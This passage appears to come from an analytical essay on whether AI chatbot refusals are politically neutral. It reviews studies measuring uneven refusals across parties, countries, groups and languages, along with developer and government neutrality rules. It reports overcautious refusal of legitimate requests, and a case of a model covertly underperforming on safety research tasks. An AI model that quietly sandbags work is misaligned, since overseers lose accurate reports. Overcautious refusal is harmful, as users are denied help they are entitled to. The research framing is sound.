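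A company may be responsible for inferences it could foresee, even if users aren't entitled to make them. It has a better excuse if the refusal clearly stated the rule and users ignored the explanation.

### An experiment on AI refusals

A direct test could use a chatbot that answers questions about elections in invented towns, to avoid spreading doubt about real elections. Every participant would read that officials had certified the result in one town and that the loser disputed it. They would then ask the chatbot who won.

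Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. In two groups, the chatbot would already have named the winners in several other towns, and in the other two it would have declined to name any. Within each pair, one group would now get the winner's name and the other a refusal. Participants would estimate the chance that the result was wrong and say which candidate, if any, they thought the chatbot and its company favoured. They could also spend part of their payment on checking the official record, which would show whether their doubts affected their behaviour.

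If users infer something from a refusal because it is an exception, it should raise doubts much more when the chatbot has named the other winners than when it has named nobody. If it raises doubts equally in both cases, users are reacting to the refusal itself, and applying the rule to everyone won't be enough to prevent the harm. A study would need about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects.

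Other groups could receive the same refusal from a human election clerk, to test whether people treat machines differently. In a version for case A, participants would rate where they think the chatbot and its company stand, on a scale from opposing to supporting legal abortion. Some participants would tell the chatbot their own view first, to test whether they then suspect it of disagreeing with them.

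Finally, the researchers could test whether people infer more or less from a refusal than the evidence supports. They could set the chatbot to refuse at the rates from the earlier calculation about case B, in which a refusal raises the chance that the result is in doubt from 10% to 25%, and tell participants those rates and the starting chance. An average estimate of 50% after a refusal would mean that participants were reading too much into it, while an average of 10% would mean that they were missing the information it contained.

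## Whether AI refusals fall evenly on opposing sides

A single user can rarely detect one-sided refusals like those in case C, but researchers can find them by giving a system paired prompts and counting how many requests it declines on each side.

### Measuring a lopsided rule

The simplest measure of uneven refusal is the percentage of requests favouring party X that the system refuses, minus the percentage of matching requests favouring party Y that it refuses. If it refuses 35% of requests favouring X and 5% of those favouring Y, the difference is 30 percentage points against X.

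A system's overall refusal rate can't show whether its refusals fall evenly on opposing sides. In the invented example below, three systems each receive 100 matched pairs of requests, and each refuses 40 of the 200.

| System | Refuses both | Refuses only X's | Refuses only Y's | Answers both | Difference | One-sided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 2 | 2 | 78 | 0 points | 4% |
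| Second | 5 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 30 points | 30% |
| Third | 5 | 15 | 15 | 65 | 0 points | 30% |

The first two systems refuse equally often, but only the second refuses one party's requests more than the other's. The third has a difference of zero even though it refuses exactly one side in 30 pairs. Pairs in which a system refuses both requests don't affect the difference, which depends only on the two columns of one-sided refusals, and these can cancel each other out. For example, the third system might refuse to write essays for gun control and essays against legal abortion. It would then refuse left and right equally often overall, but it would still treat the two sides of the abortion debate unequally. A study should therefore also report the share of one-sided pairs and break the difference down by topic.

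The share of one-sided pairs also has a weakness, because random refusals can produce such pairs. A system that refused 20% of requests at random would refuse exactly one request in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of pairs. Judging by the table, the third system could easily be refusing at random. Repeating each request several times would show whether it is, because a system that favors one side would keep refusing the same requests instead of changing its answers.

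Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran an early and much-quoted test for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, published in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024). They asked several chatbots for posts arguing for and against transgender women's participation in women's sport. All declined to argue against participation, and most agreed to argue for it. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the result is not evidence about current ones. It showed a lopsided rule on one question rather than a general preference for one political side.

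### Countries in conflict

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) applied paired requests to international conflicts. They wrote 61 descriptions of war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the countries' names. In one pair, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, then Ukrainian forces do the same to 106 Russian civilians, with every other detail unchanged. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the country under attack.

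Seven models with downloadable weights each answered 600 pairs about countries in conflict or political tension. Their full refusals varied as follows.

| Model | Responses that refused | Pairs with exactly one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% |
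| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The systems in the top two rows refuse about equally often, but GPT-OSS-120B refuses more evenly. The figures imply that when it refused at least one request in a pair, it refused both about five times in six, compared with about two times in five for Qwen3.5-122B.

The researchers also had an AI judge score how differently each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Models are inconsistent even when the countries stay the same. On a sample of these items, rewording the prompt's first line produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 for swapping the countries. But all seven models treated rival countries less evenly than control pairs, which were either invented countries or real ones with no recent conflict. The gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points and was largest for Qwen3.5-122B. Leaving out pairs with refusals lowered that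 model's score on rival countries from 4.96 to 3.56, so refusals accounted for a good part of its unevenness.

Some of the unevenness may come from knowledge of the real world rather than a preference for one country. In 22.3% of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for instance by saying that the events had not happened. A model that has learned about a real war may treat one version as plausible and the reversed version as absurd. When the researchers told the models to assume that the stated facts were true, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by 1.08 points. This suggests a different remedy from correcting a national bias, though a user whose scenario the model rejects gets a worse answer whatever the cause.

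These refusal figures don't show which country benefited. For the answers as a whole, the judge rated Ukraine as better treated than Russia in 176 pairs and Russia as better treated in 28. The split between Israel and Iran was 171 to 22 in Israel's favor. Both leans were weaker in a smaller sample where the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, so part of each lean may come from the judge rather than the answers.

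### An average that hides a bias

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found the kind of cancellation that the third invented system illustrates. The researchers asked 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, to help users gain power or reduce someone else's. In one set of requests, the user was on the side of the US and its allies, and the person who would lose power was on the side of China and its allies. Another set reversed the sides. Averaged over the models, the refusal rates for the two directions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

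The researchers then looked only at requests where the reversal changed a model's response. They subtracted the number of changes in one direction from the number in the other and divided by the total number of changes, which gives a score from −1 to 1. The second invented system would score 1 or −1, depending on which party comes first, and the other two would score 0.

To stop opposite biases from cancelling out, they took the absolute value of each model's score and subtracted the amount expected by chance. The average excess was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.19). They detected no excess when they swapped two neutral countries, or when the requests were sensitive but shifted nobody's power. Individual models therefore leaned towards one side or the other, though the average refusal rates barely showed it.

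The leanings did not cancel completely. When a user wanted to weaken someone without gaining anything, the odds of refusal were about 17% lower if the target was on the American side. The researchers found no sign that American models protected Americans or that Chinese models protected the Chinese. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

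### Social groups

A refusal can either hurt or help the party named in the request. If a user asks for an essay insulting a group, refusing protects that group, so the measure has to count the refusal in the group's favour.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests and sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now outdated. In one example, a model refused to generate stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. Refusal rates were generally highest for requests targeting transgender people, Jews, Muslims and Mexicans, and lowest for those targeting men, women, Taoists, Americans, Canadians and the French. However, GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ by gender to a statistically significant degree.

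A company could close this gap by refusing to insult the French or by agreeing to insult Mexicans, and the difference between the rates doesn't show which change would be an improvement. Since these requests were harmful whichever group they named, the mistake was mostly in complying. The argument that propaganda does more damage to groups that already face discrimination could justify extra care with requests about those groups, but not compliance with the rest.

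### Languages

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish harmless sentences about social groups, such as "A [description] is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 prompts in English and none of the same prompts in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. Since the prompts asked for nothing harmful, the better remedy would be to refuse less in English rather than more in Swahili.

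GPT-5.2's refusals were concentrated on a few groups, and 104 of the 169 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these seem to be shares of the 169 refusals. The researchers used 50 sentence templates, and 17.8% of 50 is not a whole number, while 30 out of 169 is 17.8%. If so, GPT-5.2 declined about 30 of the 50 English sentences about a Black person, or 60%.

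The researchers suggest that particular English words trigger the refusals, which would explain why translating the prompts avoids them. Their Swahili prompts were machine-translated, and native speakers found mistakes, including a mistranslation of "Sikh". These mistakes may have affected some of the comparisons, but they can hardly explain why there were no refusals for any group.

Martorell and colleagues tested models in eight languages and found that they refused requests for harmless self-advancement more often in Swahili than the eight-language average, so Swahili does not make models more permissive in general. Averaged across models, refusal rates differed between languages by at most 5 percentage points for any type of request. Individual models showed differences much larger than chance would produce, but the languages with the most refusals varied from model to model. Finding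 out whether a chatbot treats speakers of two languages alike therefore requires testing that chatbot.

The two sides in a war or a separatist conflict often speak different languages. If an AI system refuses more often in one of those languages, it could refuse one side more often than the other, even if no one trained it on the dispute.

### Politically sensitive subjects

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tried to separate political censorship from ordinary caution. Some of its 3,600 prompts came from tweets that Twitter, now X, had removed or withheld. Others came from prompts considered sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. The seven models tested fully refused between about 20% and 63% of the prompts.

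The researchers then replaced each prompt with a milder question, asking whether the model could answer questions about the prompt's topics. They reasoned that if a model refused even this, the topic must have caused the refusal, since the question itself was harmless. Refusals fell to between 0.9% and 27%. This is a lenient test of censorship, since a model can answer yes when asked about Taiwan and then refuse the first real question. The 27% figure is also weak evidence because it comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies 87% of the time, and the calculation excludes those replies.

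The models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often. Yet the paper concludes that refusals do not differ across countries. This seems to mean that a model that refuses often for one country also refuses often for the others, which can be true even if every model refuses more about China than about France. The prompts were also not strictly matched, because an AI model adapted each theme to a different country and may have made the events described more or less sensitive.

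Unlike these single tests, the study by Dai and colleagues measured refusals repeatedly, sending models 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Overall refusal rates in September were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but refusals were heavily concentrated on certain subjects. DeepSeek refused about 2.6% of all articles but 30.9% of those on subjects sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the articles on those subjects.

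Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, but GPT-5's did not. The researchers point to news coverage of the war in Gaza at the time but could not establish a cause. A test run only in early August would have missed the change.

The researchers' repeated prompts suggest that a similar rise in refusals on abortion was not due to chance. GPT-4.1 openly declined the article "Abortion" in 88 of 100 attempts and never declined the unrelated article "Skilled worker".

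Still, refusing to write about a subject doesn't necessarily favor one side. An article about Israel's image can contain praise, criticism or both, so the rise to 60% doesn't show whom GPT-4.1's refusals helped. The reason for blocking an article may also have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI's filter detected violence in 81.5% of the cases it flagged, including a text about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died. A filter like this could block more articles about one politician than another only because of events in the politicians' lives.

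### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

The question also arises in disputes between people who make a rule and people who have to live under it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes users who ask for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that have a justified exception. One user belongs to a group that leaves water in the desert for refugees, which a new law makes a crime, and wants to disable the tracker on a truck. Another, whose landlord demands reports on a Somali family's visitors, wants to send false ones saying that all is well.

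The researchers had an AI model write 1,290 such requests, covering 19 kinds of authority, from governments and armies to employers and housing associations. They rejected cases that required forgery, which a model has a separate reason to refuse, and cases in which a moderate, impartial person would not immediately see what was wrong with the rule. For comparison, they included requests to evade good rules, such as limits on how many people a building may hold.

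They then tested 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. An AI judge classed a response as helpful only if the user could follow it to do what they had asked. The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about defective rules. This figure includes deflections, such as sympathy or advice to see a lawyer, as well as flat refusals. The models did help more often when the rule was defective, with 24.6% of those requests compared with only 4.2% of requests about good rules.

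The risk of harm explains some of the refusals. The researchers judged that 57.4% of the requests about defective rules called for knowledge that could do serious harm elsewhere, such as how to defeat an alarm. The models failed to help with 88.0% of those requests, but they also failed to help with 59.6% of the rest.

The models differed widely, as these examples show.

| Model | Helped with defective rules | Helped with good rules |
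|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Grok-4 was the most helpful model, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade good rules. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite distinguished better between the two kinds of request, with a gap of 35.5 points compared with 24.5 for Grok-4.

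The judge found that 56.5% of the responses that did not help considered what might be wrong with the rule, although human reviewers thought it found such reasoning too often. It also found that about 70% of the unhelpful responses mentioned a separate harm, which again seems too high. A response that does neither is the clearest case of what the researchers call blind refusal. Their figures for the 18 configurations average about 14% of responses to requests about defective rules, ranging from 0.5% to 33.7%. The headline figure of 75.4% therefore measures how often people did not get the help they wanted, and only a minority of those refusals were blind in the strict sense.

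Some of the models' reasons for refusing were sensible. A youth counsellor wanted to delete a record showing that a boy was gay, because church elders who read it would tell his violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 declined, partly because missing records could weaken the boy's case if the abuse later came to light. The refusal is still hard to accept if the elders are about to read the file.

### Whether blind refusal sides with the rule-maker

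Judged by their effects, these refusals usually favour whoever made the rule. If a landlord wants reports that a tenant would rather not give, the tenant is more likely to comply if no one helps. Pattison and colleagues add that people used to find such advice in public forums, where it may stop appearing if users take their questions to chatbots that won't answer. For now, many users can still look elsewhere.

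Refusing to help someone break a rule does not always express support for whoever made it. A model that calls a rule unfair but declines to help break it is like a lawyer who tells a client that a law is bad but won't help the client evade it. Few people would conclude that the lawyer supports the law. By contrast, a model that replies only that workplace policies exist for important reasons is defending the rule without examining it.

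The study doesn't establish whether the models' refusal policy favors one side, because all its requests came from people trying to escape a rule. The matching request would come from the landlord, asking how to make tenants report on the Somali family or how to detect false reports. A model that refuses both the landlord and the tenant treats them evenly, while one that helps only the landlord has taken the landlord's side, whatever it says about fairness. Researchers could add these requests to the existing 1,290 cases and calculate the difference in refusal rates between the two sides.

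*PowerBench* weakly suggests that models don't simply favour the powerful. Across all requests that would shift power, the odds of refusal rose by about 36% with each step up in the user's existing standing, from newcomer to established to dominant. But those users wanted more power, and models may treat enforcing an existing rule as more innocent than acquiring new authority.

A model can also have a good reason to hesitate, because a real chatbot has only the user's side of the story. Readers of the study know that the rule is unjust because the researchers selected cases where it was. A tenant who has been harassing the neighbours could describe the landlord's rule as persecution, and a model that helped everyone with a moving story would help many people whose stories were false. This justifies caution where a mistake would hurt somebody else, but it does little to justify refusing to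 help with a rule that is absurd on its face, such as a workplace ban on wearing red.

### Unlike requests and unequal burdens

Uneven refusal rates can reflect real differences between requests. If a chatbot will report that the certified winner of an election won, but declines to write a report announcing that the loser won, it has refused only one of the two requests. That refusal is correct, since only the first report would be true.

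Even a model that applies one sensible standard to everyone can refuse one side more often if the two sides tend to ask for different things. The models in *PowerBench* refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. If one party's supporters mostly ask for help unseating a local official and the other's mostly ask for help rewriting the constitution, the second group will be refused more often even if the model has no bias against their party.

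Matching the requests more closely removes this problem only when people agree on what counts as a match. Some opponents of legal abortion think that an essay in its favour defends killing, so they would not accept that the opposing essay is equivalent. A researcher who pairs the two assumes that the positions deserve the same treatment. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot, but refusal rates can't prove it.

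Equal refusal rates can still burden the parties unequally, as in the earlier example of the candidate without a speechwriter. If a chatbot refuses 10% of each campaign's requests, a campaign that sends 1,000 receives 100 refusals, while one that depends on the chatbot and sends 10,000 receives 1,000. Comparing the refusal rates would not reveal this disparity, because they are the same.

The result also depends on which sides a researcher compares. In *Poli-Bias*, GPT-OSS-120B's refusals fell fairly evenly on the named countries. But a model that always agreed to defend the attacker and always declined to argue for the country under attack would also look even in a test that only swaps the countries' names, because it would treat Russia and Ukraine the same way in each role.

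## What an AI system can say instead of refusing

A company that defends a refusal as neutral has to compare it with the other replies its system could have given. If one of those would have been more neutral, the company needs some other reason for refusing. If they would all have favoured one side more than the refusal does, refusing may be the best choice even if it isn't perfectly neutral.

### Eight techniques

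Refusal is one of eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose for approximating political neutrality. They scored each on whether it gives users helpful information, avoids harm, is easy to interpret, treats viewpoints impartially and leaves users free to find what they want.

| Technique | What happens | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system gives no answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
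| Avoidance | It gives a related reply that doesn't answer the question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | It responds consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
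| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's overall biases | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The researchers also define the techniques formally. Avoidance, for example, means that the reply differs in meaning from the answer the user wanted by more than some threshold. Uniform neutrality means that the system gives roughly the same reply to a question when only the information about the user changes. Refusal means that the output is empty.

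That last definition may explain why refusal scores well for clarity. Fisher and colleagues say users can easily see that the model has refused, which is true when the refusal is open. But real refusals usually contain words, and users compare them with the system's other answers. Someone can understand that a chatbot has declined to name the winner of an election and still wonder what the refusal implies about the result.

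The other scores need similar qualifications. The researchers rate refusal as fair, but add that refusing only one side's requests could bias the system as a whole. They rate it as safe, but mention that it could prevent a minority group from learning its rights. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, so adding them up would prove little.

Uniform neutrality has the most favourable scores, but a developer can't use it alone to choose a reply. A chatbot would treat all its users alike whether it declined to say if abortion should be legal or told everyone that it should be. This technique is best combined with one that governs the content of the reply.

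Avoidance is probably the worst substitute for an open refusal. In the researchers' example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve students aged 5 to 18. The reply is safe but useless, and it doesn't tell the user that the model has declined to answer. Even a relevant fact can mislead, because a user who is told that schools currently receive 30% of the budget may think the model is recommending that figure.

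### Maximum equal approval

Reasonable pluralism requires someone to decide which views to include and how to present them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people on each side judge the reply. It defines the neutral reply to a controversial question of values as the one with "maximum equal approval".

To find it, researchers first measure how much each side approves of every candidate reply. They then discard any reply that another one beats, meaning that one side approves of the other reply more and the other side approves of it at least as much. The replies that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral reply, y*, is the one on the frontier whose approval differs least between the two sides:

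y* = the reply y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval of the reply. Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

Some of the study's averages show how the definition works. The researchers used the same method but made the comparison separately for each issue.

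| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

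Grok's default reply is as even as the balanced one, but both sides preferred the balanced reply, so Grok's is not on the frontier. Of the replies on the frontier, the balanced reply has the smallest difference in approval between the two sides, so it has maximum equal approval.

A refusal that scored 0.40 on both sides would favour neither, but it would lose to the balanced reply for the same reason Grok's reply did. Stray and colleagues mention refusal as an example of a reply that could have no slant and still fail to maximise approval.

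### What people approved of

The study covered 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The researchers took 200 prompts, some neutral and some heated, from Reddit posts and generated eight replies to each. Five were the default replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one reply for each side and a balanced reply, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model wrote it.

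The two sides' approval of the balanced replies differed by less than 5 points out of 100 on average. The replies had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues and were on the frontier for 17. Average approval was only slightly lower than for replies that took people's own side, at 0.68 instead of 0.74 among conservatives and 0.69 instead of 0.75 among liberals, and ratings of fairness hardly differed.

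On some issues, the balanced reply did worse than these averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for one that argued their side. The researchers attribute such large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. Replies to heated prompts also scored lower than replies to neutral ones, so a developer who tests only neutral prompts will probably overestimate approval.

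The researchers did not test a refusal, so the study can't show that people would like one less than a balanced answer. Some participants praised the one-sided replies for engaging with a controversial subject instead of refusing, which suggests they would have disliked refusals. But someone who finds the case for or against abortion offensive might rather get no answer than read a paragraph defending it. Participants were also rating replies to other people's questions, and they may be more patient with a refusal when they don't need the answer themselves. Researchers could easily test this by adding a refusal as a ninth reply.

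The results weaken one defence of refusing, which is that any substantive answer on a divisive issue will alienate half of a company's users. Every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 on both sides.

### False balance

Presenting two sides equally is misleading when one of them is simply wrong. An AI system that tends towards balance can also apply it to questions that don't need it. Fisher and colleagues asked models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought should get direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided answering another 16.7%. The model is long out of date, and an AI model classified the replies, with humans checking only a small sample. But any developer could make the same mistake by rewarding balance indiscriminately.

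Maximum equal approval would have the same problem if a developer applied it to case B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply naming the certified winner scores 0.95 among the winner's supporters and 0.20 among the loser's. A reply saying that both candidates have a reasonable claim to victory scores 0.55 among the winner's supporters and 0.60 among the loser's. Neither reply scores higher with both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the developer would choose the false one because its scores are closer together.

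Stray and colleagues study only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They still expect their method to encourage accuracy, because people will disapprove of misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave this for future research. In the invented example, the false reply wins even though the winner's supporters disapprove of it.

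A safer method is for a developer to discard inaccurate replies first, then measure approval to help choose among the rest. "She won, and anyone who denies it is lying" and "She won, and officials certified the result after a recount" name the same winner, but the loser's supporters would probably find the second easier to accept.

Deciding which views to include raises a similar difficulty. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks a fixed number of positions and guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size. If the method picks four positions, a quarter of the population is a large enough group. This seems reasonable for abortion, where a position matters partly because many people hold it. But if 30% of voters believed that the loser had won an election, the method could guarantee their view a place in the answer, however weak their evidence.

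Complaints about false balance aren't a reliable guide either. One participant objected to a balanced reply on school vouchers, which help parents pay for private schools, because the other side was "wrong". People on both sides of a moral dispute can sincerely say this. A better test is whether evidence that both sides ought to accept would settle the question. Many questions have both factual and moral parts, so a chatbot may need to state what a country's abortion law permits and then give several views on whether the law is right.

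Equal treatment may also be unfair when one side is much more powerful, as in Montefiore's example of the father and his two children. Stray and colleagues reply that their method gives each side the same weight whatever its size, so if 80% of people hold one view and 20% the other, each member of the minority counts four times as much as each member of the majority. They also argue that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. These are good reasons for a widely used chatbot to treat both sides equally by default, but they don't show that equal treatment is always fair.

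### What developers and governments require

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. It lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as one way of doing so, along with manipulation and concealing relevant facts. In a separate guideline, OpenAI explains that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

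OpenAI gives the example of a question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The Chinese government censors discussion of the massacre, so refusing to discuss it helps keep things as they are. OpenAI also rejects a reply that describes the square's history and monuments without mentioning the protests.

OpenAI's reason does not fit case B. The status quo there is a certified winner, so by that reasoning a refusal would endorse the winner, but it is more likely to help the loser. Another passage in the same document explains the problem better. OpenAI counts it as "lying by omission" when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The winner's name is such information for a user who doesn't know who won.

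On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants its models to give relevant context and perspectives without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery. It also wants them to generally argue for any position on request. It objects to a model refusing to argue for a three-storey limit on buildings, even if the model explains why the limit might be harmful. Under these rules, the chatbot in case A may withhold its verdict, but the one in case C should write both essays.

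The October 2026 version keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) also reports that the model can take a side when asked. The rule against guessing rules out reflective neutrality as a default, since a model may not adopt users' politics just because it has worked out what they are. The new version also makes human agency one of its five values. Newsroom America explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which a bare refusal rarely does.

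Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution of January 2026, which says that unhelpfulness has real downsides and is not automatically safe. The company also wants Claude to serve people across political divides as a judge or civil servant would, which includes not volunteering opinions on divisive issues. Claude may decline to give its view even when asked directly, but mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic says this reticence does not excuse false balance.

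In July 2025, as Stray and colleagues note, the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also requires models to be truthful when users want factual information. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideological dogmas that a model must not favour. Opponents could fairly object that a rule about neutrality shouldn't single out ideas from one side. The order also creates an incentive to refuse, because a contractor worried about losing its contract may find refusal safer than defending a balanced answer.

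AI companies have responded by tuning their models with their own tests of neutrality. Stray and colleagues criticise these tests for considering only a liberal–conservative divide, leaving out human judges and not rigorously defining terms such as "bias". Participants in their study often held both liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the usual divide particularly badly. A model could therefore pass a test of partisan balance and still favour one side on unions or the death penalty.

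### Declining openly and quietly giving less

If a developer wants its chatbot to withhold something, the chatbot can say so or give a worse answer without comment. Either way, the user doesn't get the answer they wanted, but an open refusal lets them know they need to look elsewhere. A student who receives a deliberately weak essay against legal abortion may hand it in, or conclude that the position has no better arguments.

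In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a real case of covert withholding. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when coding work was presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when matched work was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these safety tasks.

The model's objections may have been reasonable in some of those cases, but hiding them prevented anyone from answering them. The same is true of political requests. A user can challenge an open refusal, a journalist can report it and a researcher can count it, but none of this is likely with a deliberately weak essay. Anthropic's constitution also says it is dishonest to give a deliberately weakened answer while presenting it as a genuine attempt, though it doesn't require Claude always to explain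 why it is declining.

Openness is therefore a minimum requirement for any refusal, but it doesn't make a refusal even-handed. A chatbot that openly declines every request from one party still favours the other.

### What each view asks of a refusal

People who think declining is neutral can defend a refusal only if it leaves users as free to make up their minds as they were before. The chatbot should therefore withhold as little as possible. A company that wants to avoid influencing people's views on abortion has a reason to withhold a verdict, but not the arguments or the current law. On this view, the chatbot should also answer when the user is entitled to the answer, as a voter is on a county's election website.

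If not answering favours one side, a developer has to ask who would lose by the refusal and whether another reply would reduce the loss. The main remedy is to answer settled questions. When the system can't answer, it should refer the user to a carefully chosen source that can. An election office is a suitable source for a certified result. A chatbot that sent everyone who asked about abortion to a campaign group on one side would help that side more than most verdicts of its own could.

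If a refusal can convey a message, the AI system should word it to give users the real reason and avoid suggesting a false one. Stating the rule and its scope is most useful, as in "I don't report the results of any election." The system can also say that its refusal isn't a verdict, for instance by adding that it doesn't mean the result is in doubt.

Such a disclaimer works only if it is true and users have reason to believe it. If the chatbot names the winners of every other election, saying that its refusal means nothing may only make users more suspicious. "I don't give verdicts on this question" is also safer than "I have no opinion", which users may not believe.

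On the view that the rule behind a refusal takes the side, better wording isn't enough. Before release, the developer should send the system matched requests from both sides, repeat them to allow for chance, and compare the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals. It should also publish the rule so that outsiders can check it. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its Spec was intended to cover all the reasons it wants its models to have for refusing. Critics can compare those reasons with the models' behaviour, though the list itself can't reveal an accidental bias.

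These demands can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot who won various elections, and 100 of them ask about the one disputed result. If the chatbot refuses to discuss only disputed elections, those 100 people get no answer and may come to doubt the result. If it refuses to report any election result, its refusal no longer suggests that a particular result is in doubt, but all 1,000 people go without an answer. People who worry mainly about what refusals convey would prefer the broader rule, while those who worry about losing information would prefer the narrower one. If the chatbot can reliably name the winners, answering everyone avoids both problems, so the broader rule makes sense only when the chatbot can't do that.

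### The three cases redesigned

In case A, the chatbot can still withhold its verdict, but it should offer other help instead. A user who asks whether abortion should be legal might receive this reply: "I don't give a verdict on this to anyone, whatever their view. I can set out the main positions and the strongest arguments for each, or explain the law where you live." The user then knows that the same rule applies to everyone and that the chatbot will still discuss the subject.

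If the user accepts the offer, the answer should include intermediate positions, such as allowing abortion up to a certain week, so that the dispute doesn't seem to have only two sides. Supporters of each position could check whether the chatbot has presented their case as well as they would. The developer should also test whether the chatbot gives the same reply to a user who calls abortion murder as to one who calls banning it tyranny.

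When a user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 approves a playful reply in which the model flips an imaginary coin and announces "YES". The coin makes it obvious that the answer isn't a considered judgement. In a debate about abortion, though, many people would find the joke offensive, and someone could quote the answer without mentioning the coin, so politely repeating the rule is safer.

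In Case B, the AI system should answer the question rather than improve its refusal. A suitable reply would be: "Maria Lopez won, and the state certified the result on 2 December. Her opponent alleges fraud, but two courts examined the evidence and rejected the claim." This mentions the dispute without presenting the result as unsettled. The developer can test the rule on pairs of elections in which the winning party and the party disputing the result are swapped.

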